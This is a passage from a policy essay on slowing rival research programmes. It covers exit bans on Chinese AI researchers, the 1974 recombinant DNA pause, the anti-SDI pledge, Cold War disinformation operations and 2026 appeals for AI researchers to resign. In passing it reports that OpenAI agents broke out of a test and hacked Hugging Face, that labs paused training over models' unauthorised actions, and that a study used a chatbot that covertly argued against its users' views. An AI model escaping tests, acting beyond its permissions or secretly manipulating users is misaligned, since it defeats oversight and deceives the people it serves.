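Supporters of the restrictions argue that the United States should not train people who may later work for China's armed forces. The risk is real, since some returnees now lead Chinese AI companies, although none of those named here is known to do military work. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, argued that closing off exchange weakens America's supply of talent more than it harms China. The follow-up of the 100 researchers supports Simon. If nearly nine in ten Chinese researchers in America are still there six years later, the country loses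 more than it gains by refusing ten students to keep one from going home with what they learned, unless that one would do exceptional harm.

For the Chinese government, an American visa refusal has the same effect as an exit ban. It keeps a researcher in China, but the researcher blames the US government instead of China's.

### Whether exit restrictions hold researchers or hurry them out

Exit restrictions can keep the people they name in the country. A senior DeepSeek engineer who needs official permission for every trip is unlikely to travel to California for a job interview. Such people have the most valuable knowledge, so a recruiter who wants to slow a programme would approach them first. The restrictions also make every secret approach riskier for both sides, as the CIA found with Iranian scientists whose government watched them.

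But the list includes only people who have already become important, so younger researchers can avoid it by leaving early. Bloomberg suggested that Chinese specialists with global ambitions may have to choose between staying for good and going abroad early in their careers, according to InternetUA. When the September regulation came out, Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, advised people to leave while they still could, according to 阿波罗新闻网's *北京新规第四条最恐怖* (2026).

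An invented example shows how the two effects could offset each other. Suppose that, of every 1,000 Chinese AI graduates, 200 go abroad in their twenties and another 40 leave later as senior staff. Restrictions that stop all 40 but lead 50 more graduates to go early would increase total departures from 240 to 250. China might still accept losing the 50, some of whom would have become leading researchers, because they do not yet know how its best models work and the 40 do. An American government that wants to slow Chinese AI soon would gain much less from the 50 than from the 40, because their departure would not affect China's programme for years.

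No data yet show which effect is larger. The Carnegie figures cover 2025, before the reported limits on private companies, so those limits did not cause the rise in the share who stayed from 57% to 69%. Jobs at home and obstacles abroad had been keeping researchers in China without an exit ban, so the restrictions seem partly unnecessary. They could make researchers less willing to stay, and could also slow Chinese research slightly by reducing contact with colleagues abroad.

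Restrictions on leaving may also discourage people from coming back. A Chinese researcher at an American laboratory who accepts an offer from Tencent may now need permission for every later trip abroad, and perhaps for their family's trips as well. Chinese companies would have to pay returnees more or go without some of them. The United States would benefit only if it let those researchers stay. Those on temporary visas cannot be sure that it will, partly because some applications for a new visa carry a $100,000 fee.

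## Earlier campaigns to change what scientists worked on

Scientists can also slow a field by refusing to do part of its work, without changing employer or country. In 1974 American biologists persuaded colleagues around the world to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, and in 1985 American physicists began pledging to refuse money for missile defence. In the 1960s the US government tried deception, giving the Soviet Union the formula for a nerve gas that American chemists could not turn into a weapon.

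### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. The bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so a dangerous gene might have spread. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the risk. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered seven colleagues at MIT to discuss the request, and they wrote an open letter, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

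Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first was making plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to produce toxins, that they lacked. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only that colleagues think carefully before putting animal genes into bacteria, which was a much larger class of work. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee to test the hazards and write guidelines. They acknowledged that the danger was hypothetical and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

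The pause lasted from July 1974 to February 1975, when scientists from many countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They decided that the research should resume under strict guidelines, though some of the best-known participants objected. In 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that matched precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and still prohibited a few experiments, such as cloning genes for potent toxins.

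Berg, who had organised the moratorium, wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that it was "universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine agrees. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a secret violation could have gone unnoticed. But biologists build careers by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation.

The pause itself could have delayed most of the deferred work by at most seven months, although the guidelines added some further delay. Neither seems to have held the field back for long. Berg recalled that useful products took longer than biologists had predicted in 1975, but he blamed unexpected technical difficulties. By 2004 scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments with no documented harm to public health. Berg already had doubts about the pause in 1977, when he said in a television interview,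 quoted by the history of science magazine Distillations, that the halt had been right at the time but that he didn't know what he would decide if he had to choose again.

### Why biologists complied

Few laboratories could do these experiments in 1974, and several of the letter's 11 signatories ran the leading ones. Two of the signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had put some of the first recombinant plasmids into bacteria. Other biologists could therefore stop without worrying that the leading laboratories would use the pause to get further ahead.

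A pause that needs every laboratory to comply becomes much harder to keep as a field grows. If each laboratory has a 99% chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is 82% with 20 laboratories and 13% with 200. These numbers are invented, and real laboratories watch one another, so their decisions are not independent.

Complying also required little sacrifice. Biologists gave up only two types of experiment and knew that a conference would reconsider the matter early the next year. Many depended on the NIH for money, so anyone who ignored the letter risked annoying the agency that would probably write the permanent rules. Berg added that the scientists wanted the research to continue and did not want outsiders to set the conditions. By acting early, they avoided restrictive national legislation.

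When scientists paused recombinant DNA research, hardly anyone stood to make a fortune from it. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first big company based on the technology, in 1976, after the pause had ended. Berg doubted that a similar conference could settle later disputes, such as those over embryonic stem cells, partly because economic self-interest and disagreements about basic values would make agreement harder. Financial interests are also an obstacle to appeals to AI researchers.

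The Soviet Union was outside all of this. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the Soviet decision to build a new generation of biological weapons to between 1969 and 1971. Work began in about 1972, the year the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, and relied on genetic engineering. Soviet scientists went on to create anthrax and tularaemia bacteria that resisted several drugs, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Berg and his colleagues had asked the world to defer experiments much like these.

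The Soviet documents remain classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the pause affected Soviet work. The weapons programme was secretly breaking a treaty, so its leaders had little reason to obey a letter in a scientific journal. The pause may still have hindered them, because Soviet biology lagged behind Western biology and they had fewer new results to copy while Western laboratories waited. Critics later complained that the Asilomar participants had ignored biological warfare. Berg replied that this and other misuses were "still far in the future" and that the immediate question was whether the planned experiments were safe. His reply fairly described what the participants knew, but the Soviet weapons programme was already a few years old.

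### The missile-defence pledge

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars, a programme to research defences against nuclear missiles, including defences based in space. In the spring of 1985 its managers began recruiting university scientists and described the response as overwhelming. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois then started a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". Its text, which the American Physical Society reproduces, says that scientists who worked on SDI would lend their institutions' names to a programme of dubious validity just when it was seeking more support from Congress. The organisers thus hoped to hurt SDI's reputation as well as its recruitment.

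By October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and a majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, Physics Today reported, with majorities in 59 physics departments. They included 57% of the faculty in the 20 top-ranked departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. John Kogut, a physicist at Illinois and one of the organisers, later claimed nearly 7,000 signatures, including those of 21 Nobel laureates, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*. A rival petition in favour of SDI had about 90 names, according to Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics*.

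Even so, SDI did not run short of applicants. Its office told the Los Angeles Times that universities had sent 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and that it could afford to fund only a tenth of them. Researchers would have had to withdraw about 2,700 proposals before any of the money went unspent.

The pledge could still have lowered the quality of the research SDI funded. Suppose the office would have received 6,000 proposals without the pledge. It would then have funded the best 5% instead of the best 10%, which might matter a good deal if a few proposals were far better than the rest. James Ionson, SDI's chief scientist, denied any such effect and said that most signatories worked in fields SDI did not need. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but many signatories, such as particle theorists, probably did give up nothing by promising not to build space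 lasers.

Universities did only a small part of the programme's work. Most of it went to weapons laboratories and defence contractors, whose employees the pledge did not address. One of those employees, Peter Hagelstein, whose design for an X-ray laser had helped inspire SDI, resigned from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, according to The Scientist's *So They Say*. If star scientists matter as much as they did in German universities, his departure may have hurt the programme more than hundreds of signatures from people it had no plans to hire.

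SDI's budget grew from about $1.4 billion for 1985 to more than $3 billion for 1987. Each year Congress gave Reagan less than he requested, and the organisers could reasonably hope that they had contributed. But Congress was also worried about the budget deficit and breaking the treaty that limited missile defences, so nobody can say how much of the shortfall was due to the physicists. The British version of the pledge had a similar result. By late 1986, 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments it reached had signed, yet Britain had received £25.7 million from SDI, Physics Today reported in February 1987.

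The pledge did not bind Soviet scientists, so any delay fell on the signatories' own country and its allies. The signatories did not regard this as a defect. Kogut argued that space weapons would invite a first strike and make nuclear war more likely. On that view, Americans would be safer without them whatever the Soviet Union did. Soviet officials also wanted SDI stopped, but they could hardly have organised such a campaign themselves. American physicists signed because colleagues in their own departments asked them to, and evidence of Soviet backing would probably have ruined the pledge.

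### Operation Shocker

The US government got around that problem with a messenger the Soviet Union believed was its own spy. In 1959 the FBI sent an army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, to play volleyball at a YMCA near the White House, where a Soviet intelligence officer also played. After six months the officer invited him to dinner. Soviet intelligence distrusted people who walked into an embassy and offered secrets, but its own officer seemed to have discovered Cassidy. For the next 21 years, Cassidy pretended to spy for the Soviet Union. The journalist David Wise, who uncovered the operation, described it in C-SPAN's *Cassidy's Run* (2000), an interview about his book of the same title.

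From 1962 to 1969 Cassidy worked at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, where the army developed nerve gas. He gave the Soviets thousands of pages of genuine secrets to win their trust, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved each one. The Joint Chiefs then approved a deception. Edgewood's chemists had made a very deadly gas, which Wise calls GJ, but it was too unstable to store in a weapon. Cassidy gave the Soviets the formula in the hope that they would spend time and money trying to make it usable.

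The evidence that the operation aimed to waste Soviet effort is fairly good. Wise conducted about 450 interviews with 200 people, although he described this purpose as something that had been "explained to me", and the Pentagon refused to release its files. The operation also had other purposes. It helped the FBI identify ten Soviet agents and learn their methods, which would have justified much of the expense even if no Soviet chemist had ever worked on GJ. Two FBI agents died in 1977 when their surveillance plane crashed while they were following one of the spies.

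Much less is known about what the Soviets did with the formula. Wise found Cassidy's main handler in Moscow, but the man refused to meet him. No public record shows how many chemists worked on GJ, or for how long. Competent chemists would presumably have discovered the instability eventually, as the Americans had, so the Soviets probably wasted only limited effort on it. The operation also risked the Soviets solving the problem and gaining a new weapon.

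Penguin Random House's description of Wise's book *Cassidy's Run* (2000) suggests that the ploy "could have spurred" Moscow to create the world's most powerful nerve gas. This refers to Novichok, a family of Soviet nerve agents that Wise described as ten times more powerful than anything in the American arsenal. He had interviewed Vil Mirzayanov, the chemist who revealed its existence. But in the C-SPAN interview Wise told the stories of GJ and Novichok without saying that one had led to the other. A Soviet chemist who worked on the programme, quoted in the Daily Herald's *A Cold War poison resurfaces in a quiet English town*, said the main goal was a workable binary weapon, whose ingredients are safer to handle until they mix, and that Soviet leaders wanted to counter the Americans. The Soviet Union had plenty of other reasons to pursue nerve agents, so the claim that Cassidy inspired Novichok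 is possible but weak.

Such a deception can backfire. Suppose a rival has 100 chemists and the false lead occupies 20 of them, leaving 80 on useful research. If the rival's leaders also conclude from the same documents that the other side is working hard on new weapons, they may take fright and hire another 30 chemists, which raises the number on useful research to 110. The deception slows the rival only if it diverts more people than it causes the rival to add.

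### False reports about American germ weapons

A parallel deception about biological weapons may have backfired in this way. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and around that time American intelligence was feeding the Soviet Union false reports that a secret programme existed. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, identified one of the messengers as Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans.

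Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme, called this "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Bangor Daily News reported that they thought Soviet officials had increased production of an anthrax weapon at least partly in the belief that the United States was doing the same. In their view, the false reports "may have led to" a massive expansion of the anthrax programme.

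This is better evidence than anyone has produced for Novichok, because many of the Soviet scientists believed they were matching an American effort. It doesn't show that the deception caused that belief, which some officials already held. Zilinskas noted that even managers in the civilian part of the programme lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions. He also gave other reasons for the expansion, including the ambitions of Soviet biologists. Their science had fallen badly behind, and they used the promise of new weapons to bring genetic engineering into Soviet laboratories. The false reports probably strengthened a case that those biologists and the military were already making.

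### When refusal holds

For Soviet biologists, weapons work was the route into the most exciting part of their field, whereas Berg's American colleagues could defer two types of experiment and still do excellent research. The physicists who signed the SDI pledge mostly had other grants and university posts. Hagelstein had a harder choice. The Scientist reported that he sold his house, told the laboratory that he had flu and went into hiding. Refusing tends to be hardest for the people a programme most needs, so a long list of people who have refused can greatly exaggerate how much labour the programme has lost.

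People also have to know whether others are keeping to the agreement. In 1939 a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic research so that Germany could not use it. Time's *Doomsday* recalled this precedent in its account of the 1974 pause. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the effort soon collapsed. Publishing showed that the group was not complying, but it also removed everyone else's reason to hold back. No such paper appeared in 1974. Western biologists might have found the pause harder to accept if they had known what Soviet laboratories were planning, but American intelligence on the Soviet programme was poor throughout the 1970s.

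Whether that ignorance mattered depends on what the biologists feared. Berg and his colleagues worried about accidents, and each laboratory that paused made one less likely, even if a laboratory in Siberia carried on. If they had feared that the Soviet Union would be first to turn the technique into a weapon, a pause that left Soviet scientists free to continue would have increased the danger. Kogut's argument against SDI did not depend on Soviet restraint either. An appeal to people who mainly fear losing to a rival has to show that the rival is stopping too.

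Berg thought that the public had trusted the biologists because they were warning about their own work and stood to lose by it. Nixon also gave something up when he publicly ended the American biological weapons programme. But Soviet intelligence received false reports that the programme was continuing, from agents whom it trusted more than it trusted an American president. The reports may have diverted some Soviet effort, but they also made it harder for the United States to convince the Soviet Union that it had stopped. Into the 1990s, many former Soviet weapons scientists still believed that the American programme had continued.

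## Appeals to AI researchers to stop or to leave

In April 2022 a pseudonymous writer called lc proposed asking AI researchers to give up far more than the biologists of 1974 had. lc argued for persuading leading researchers to stop working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The post, *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*, appeared on LessWrong, an internet forum popular with people who worry about AI.

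### A plan modelled on Israel's campaign against Iran

lc's model was Israel, which feared that Iran would build a nuclear weapon and use it. Israel developed missile defences but was too pessimistic to rely on them, so it also tried to delay the Iranian programme. Many people who feared AGI were just as pessimistic about alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Yet they put nearly all their work into alignment, their equivalent of missile defence, and hardly any into gaining time. lc borrowed Israel's aim but not its violence. The plan was to talk to researchers at laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI. lc had already tried this on members of EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds open AI models, and the conversation had gone reasonably well.

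Readers objected that hostility would make researchers more resistant. A researcher who is told that their work is hastening the apocalypse will probably take offence, and may ignore better arguments later. EleutherAI's members were an easy audience because they already thought alignment mattered, which most researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI did not. lc agreed that each laboratory would need a different approach. The objection about hostility applies only to rude appeals, and colleagues can say things to each other that would sound like an attack from a stranger.

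Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew a couple of hundred people at most. In April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Whatever the attacker's motive, such violence gives laboratories more reason to treat peaceful critics as a threat.

Another reader pointed out that the researchers most open to persuasion are those who already worry about the risks, so the least careful would be left to build AGI. lc replied that nobody would leave Iran's nuclear scientists in place in the hope that they might restrain more radical colleagues. But lc did not want people really working on alignment to quit. lc also thought that researchers who became worried would more likely keep their jobs out of inertia, and could then push their employers towards safer work.

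Suppose, for example, that a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are careful. An appeal persuades 100 of the careful ones to leave, and the company replaces them with equally skilled people, a fifth of whom are careful. The company now has 120 careful researchers instead of 200, and it works as fast as before.

That example assumes, as lc's critics did, that the company can find equally skilled people. The critics thought there was a nearly unlimited supply of researchers in neighbouring fields, and plenty of laboratories to employ them. lc answered that very few people could do this work at the highest level, and guessed that second-tier laboratories were already ten times less effective than DeepMind. lc also wanted researchers to leave the field, not move to another company. But lc conceded that delay would probably stop working once everyone knew that AGI could be built for $1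 billion to $10 billion, because the leading laboratories would have few secrets left to discover. Nobody has shown that such a sum is enough, but Anthropic alone spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. Several companies are also now close enough to the frontier to continue if one of them stops, so the case that a few people are irreplaceable is weaker than it was in 2022.

### Google and Project Maven

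Employees had already made Google give up a military AI project. In 2017 the company began helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter telling their chief executive that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would let the contract lapse the following year. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

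Google had little to lose by giving way. The contract was tiny compared with its other revenue, while good machine-learning engineers were scarce and competitors wanted to hire them. The Pentagon lost less than the protesters might have hoped, because other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work, and Maven grew into one of the Pentagon's main AI systems.

In February 2025 Google dropped the weapons pledge, which had lasted less than seven years. Two of its executives defended the new principles by citing the global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win. Google could end the pledge without anyone's consent, and its employees had less influence by then. In 2024 the company had dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

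Maven's opponents asked for much less than lc did. Google could drop a minor contract and keep earning money as before, but Anthropic and OpenAI have no other business to fall back on if they stop building frontier models.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced his statement. Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that those at Anthropic had but believed they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. According to AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he was leaving the industry altogether, so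 unlike Meta's recruits, he would not speed up a competitor.

Coxon asked other researchers whether they wanted to keep their heads down or use the moment "to call for different conditions", but he did not tell them to resign. He hoped American laboratories would agree on how fast to develop AI, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

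Two people who worked on safety also left. Joe Benton had quit Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, where he would assess AI companies from outside. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that there would be no political will for restraint while the public could not see what happened inside the companies. David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He said that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

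On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern deep learning, urged staff who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) granted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of getting the next model ready to ship. He also said he had played down the dangers himself for years because he needed to believe that the work he loved was harmless. He was appealing to the same people lc had wanted to leave alone.

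A single resignation has almost no direct effect on the speed of research. If a company with 1,000 researchers loses one and never replaces them, a two-year project finishes about seven hours late under the illustrative Cobb-Douglas formula. Later releases gave no sign that the departures had slowed OpenAI or Anthropic, though models released in the autumn mostly reflect work finished earlier.

Coxon's resignation had a much larger effect on public debate. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) reports that his statement drew more than 115 million views, and *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere called for new safety rules. Those calls may not lead to rules, however. The resignation was also well timed, because people were already alarmed that OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of a test and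 hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Some of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him but stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned. Nolan (2026) reported both statements in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. So lc was right that worried people would mostly keep their jobs.

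They may have slowed research more than those who left. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, partly in response to such concerns, took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. The hacking incidents were probably the bigger reason. The pauses also did not cover all training, since OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

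If all the signatories had resigned instead, the delay would still have been modest. If the frontier companies employ 10,000 researchers and engineers in total, and 1,300 leave AI for good without being replaced, a two-year project would take about six weeks longer. Unlike poaching, this would delay the frontier itself, but no appeal has come close to causing a walkout of that size.

### Whether worried researchers should leave

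Grace had tried in 2022 to answer an objection to slowing down from the blogger Scott Alexander. In the autumn of 2026, Alexander attacked the appeals to quit, calling the strategy SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition of SURA, under which careful companies and countries should stop even if they expect others to keep racing, and careful employees should quit whatever their role and however their employer compares with its competitors.

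Alexander wants a global pause as much as SURA's supporters do, but he thinks it probably won't happen, so he also wants a fallback, which he calls Plan C. Under this plan, the most careful companies would get as far ahead as they could, stop just before AI became truly dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe. In a later reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he said that a pause among those companies was his second choice, after one that included governments. Careful people weaken Plan C when they quit these companies.

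The fallback requires a lead, and there may not be one. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026), another pseudonymous LessWrong writer, expected Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. CA23 took this as a reason to doubt the strategy, since a month is very little time for a problem that Hubinger says his company has no plan to solve. Departures could also easily erase such a short lead, since by the Cobb-Douglas formula permanently losing a tenth of its researchers sets a company back about a month. A walkout at Anthropic alone might therefore do little except put OpenAI or Meta ahead.

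Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C is equivalent to cruder calls for American dominance, because both tell people who think they are the good guys to accelerate. Chinese developers can reason the same way, and if everyone does, the result is a race. This is a strong argument against a policy for everyone, but it is weaker as advice to one employee, whose resignation does not make anybody else resign.

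Much of the dispute is about who would replace a researcher who leaves. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argued that someone just as talented would fill any alignment post at a frontier company, but would care less about catastrophe and more about releasing the current model. A commenter replied that if the replacement is just as good, the person who leaves can do something more useful with nothing lost. The commenter also doubted the premise, having seen posts stay empty or go to weaker candidates. Halberstadt admitted having no tidy answer to why the same reasoning would not justify taking a job that makes models more capable.

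The effect of a researcher leaving probably depends more on what they work on than on how worried they are. When a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves, the company loses a little speed and no safety work, but when someone like Robinson leaves, it loses a person whose job was to look for dangers. Some people think losing safety researchers also slows the company, because alignment work speeds up releases by making models behave well enough to sell. That is plausible for routine work on current models but much less so for research on future ones. Bengio's appeal would have weakened safety less if he had addressed it to the people who make models more capable, but they are also the least likely to listen to him.

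Mowshowitz accepted that an extreme version of SURA could damage the fallback, but thought that a reasonable number of public departures might help both plans by making a pause more likely. Suppose, hypothetically, that Coxon's resignation raised the chance of a common limit on research compute by a tenth of a percentage point. In Gan's baseline scenario, such a limit lengthens an 18-month passage to 69 months, so the expected delay is about a day and a half, or five times the direct effect of his absence. Most of the value of resigning therefore seems to come from being heard, and the tenth person to resign with the same warning will get less attention than the first.

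### Reputation and pay

Researchers who leave AI companies can forfeit valuable shares. Antonin noted that Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, when the company was preparing to go public at a value that could approach $2 trillion. The same progress that alarms researchers has made their shares more valuable, so those asked to leave for reasons of conscience stand to lose more money each year.

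Someone who wants researchers to leave could reduce that loss. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and in October Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work. If none of it went to compute, $200 million would employ 40 people for five years at $1 million a year each. Some of Meta's offers to individual researchers reportedly reached $300 million over four years. A nonprofit can't match that pay, so it has to recruit people who care more about something other than money.

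lc thought that the top laboratories in 2022 were competing for intellectual achievement and status more than for power. If so, making frontier research disreputable could work where arguments about risk had failed. The physicists' pledge tried to do the same to missile defence. Frontier AI research has not become disreputable. A senior researcher can say in public that their industry may cause human extinction and keep working in it, with their reputation intact or even improved.

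Stigma would also have the selection problem that lc's readers noticed, because it would discourage only the people who care what the critics think of them.

A worried government has more money than the critics and could pay researchers to leave the field, which would avoid handing their knowledge to a competitor. If 100 researchers would leave for $10 million each, an invented figure, this would cost $1 billion. That is a tenth of the cost of causing the same delay by hiring them away at $100 million each. Some of the money paid to researchers to leave would go to people who were about to retire anyway.

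### Covert persuasion

A state might instead try to change researchers' minds without telling them who was doing it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly.

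The two groups probably heard very different amounts of argument, because a hidden persuader has to wait for the subject to arise, while an open one can discuss it throughout. The gap therefore does not prove that secrecy itself weakens persuasion. But a covert campaign would face the same limit, since a chatbot that kept bringing up the dangers of AI would soon reveal its purpose.

Voters are a poor stand-in for AI researchers. A voter loses nothing by changing their mind about an economic policy, while a researcher who acts on a new belief may lose a career and a fortune. Researchers also know the subject far better and can check a suspicious argument with colleagues. But they frequently talk to chatbots about AI, so a chatbot secretly trying to persuade them would have many more chances.

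Even a generous reading of the results implies little delay. Suppose that each percentage point means 1% of researchers change their minds, and that one in 20 of those then leaves the field. At a company with 1,000 researchers, the covert campaign would remove at most one person. If open argument worked as well on researchers as it did on the participants, it would remove about ten, and a two-year project would finish three days late.

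Doubt about the danger is probably not the main reason researchers stay. Hubinger works at Anthropic even though he thinks AI may well kill everyone. Bengio recounts that Coxon, in *Time*, described a mood close to fatalism among colleagues, who had accepted the race as a fact and tried to make their own part of it safe. Propaganda that made such people more frightened would not give them a reason to think that leaving would help.

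Discovery would also do harm. If reporters found that a foreign government had paid for an appeal to American researchers, companies could dismiss every later warning, even the sincere ones, as enemy propaganda. Open argument carries no such risk. It also works better for people who are right, while rhetoric works equally well for anyone, as Alexander wrote in an older essay that Buterin quotes against him.

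### Researchers in China and one-sided restraint

Nearly all the appeals of 2026 were in English and concerned American companies. Coxon posted his on X, which China blocks. *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a blunt post urging readers to quit, is unusual in listing Baidu alongside Anthropic and Google, but it appeared on an English-language forum that Baidu's engineers are unlikely to read. The appeals do reach the many Chinese researchers who work in the United States.

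The arguments are familiar in China. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other senior Chinese researchers met Bengio in Beijing and signed a joint statement on limits that AI development should not cross. But the Chinese signatories were mostly academics, and no resignation from DeepSeek or Alibaba has attracted attention like Coxon's. Someone who left a Chinese company with a public warning would be criticising an industry that the state treats as a national asset. Censors could remove the warning within hours, and anyone on the list of staff who need approval to travel could not easily go abroad to repeat it. So even a Chinese researcher who fully agreed with Coxon's statement would have less to gain by copying it.

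If appeals work only in the West, they slow the leader but not the follower. How much this delays the frontier depends on how much the follower relies on the leader. Suppose American laboratories are 24 months from some result and Chinese ones are four months behind them, which was roughly the gap between the best closed and open-weight models in June 2026. If every American laboratory stopped and the Chinese ones kept up their speed, the result would come four months later. But Chinese developers also learn from American models. If they slowed to two-thirds of their usual speed once they had caught up and had nobody to copy, the last 24 months of work would take 36, and the result would come 16 months later. The 24 months and the two-thirds are invented for illustration, but China would reach the result first in both cases.

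Whether four extra months are worth it depends on what one fears. Bengio rejects the argument that the United States must build such systems before China, because he thinks neither country can build them safely. On his view, the extra months are a gain whichever country comes first. Someone who fears Chinese dominance more than loss of control would see the same delay as a disaster. Anthropic's staff make a similar judgement about OpenAI, so the argument about China closely resembles the one inside American laboratories.

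One way to reduce the risk is to make restraint conditional. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposed that one frontier company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. The company would risk losing only the time it spent paused, though even that could put it behind if its lead were under a month. Irving also admitted that a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were really following, something companies are not good at.

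Individuals could make conditional promises as well. One Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable has written that they would probably quit if they thought large fractions of the staff at other laboratories felt the same way, but that they saw no sign of it. A pledge that took effect only once, say, a third of researchers at every leading company had signed would test whether others felt the same way, without requiring anyone to act first. Companies can't easily make such a deal because, as Benton warned, agreeing to restrain themselves together could expose them to antitrust claims. Including DeepSeek's researchers in a pledge would be harder, because their American counterparts would have no good way to check that they had kept it.

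These appeals are of little use to a government that wants to slow a particular rival. The US government could translate them into Chinese, but DeepSeek's engineers would have good reason to distrust a request to stop from a competing country, especially while American companies continued their own frontier research. The request would be more believable if American laboratories had already slowed down.

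## Sanctions, sabotage and air strikes against Iran's nuclear programme

Governments trying to slow a foreign programme have used economic sanctions far more often than they have tried to persuade its scientists to stop. The United States and Israel have also used sabotage, killings and air strikes against Iran, and in 2015 six world powers negotiated limits on its nuclear programme in return for lifting sanctions. Hardly any other project has faced so many methods. Comparisons between them are still imperfect because the methods overlapped, Iran denies ever having wanted a bomb, and nobody knows how fast the programme would have moved if left alone.

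Most of the dispute concerns enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235. Centrifuges raise that share to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. Analysts often track the programme by its breakout time, which is how long Iran would need, from the decision to do so, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building a working bomb from that uranium would take longer.

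### How often sanctions succeed

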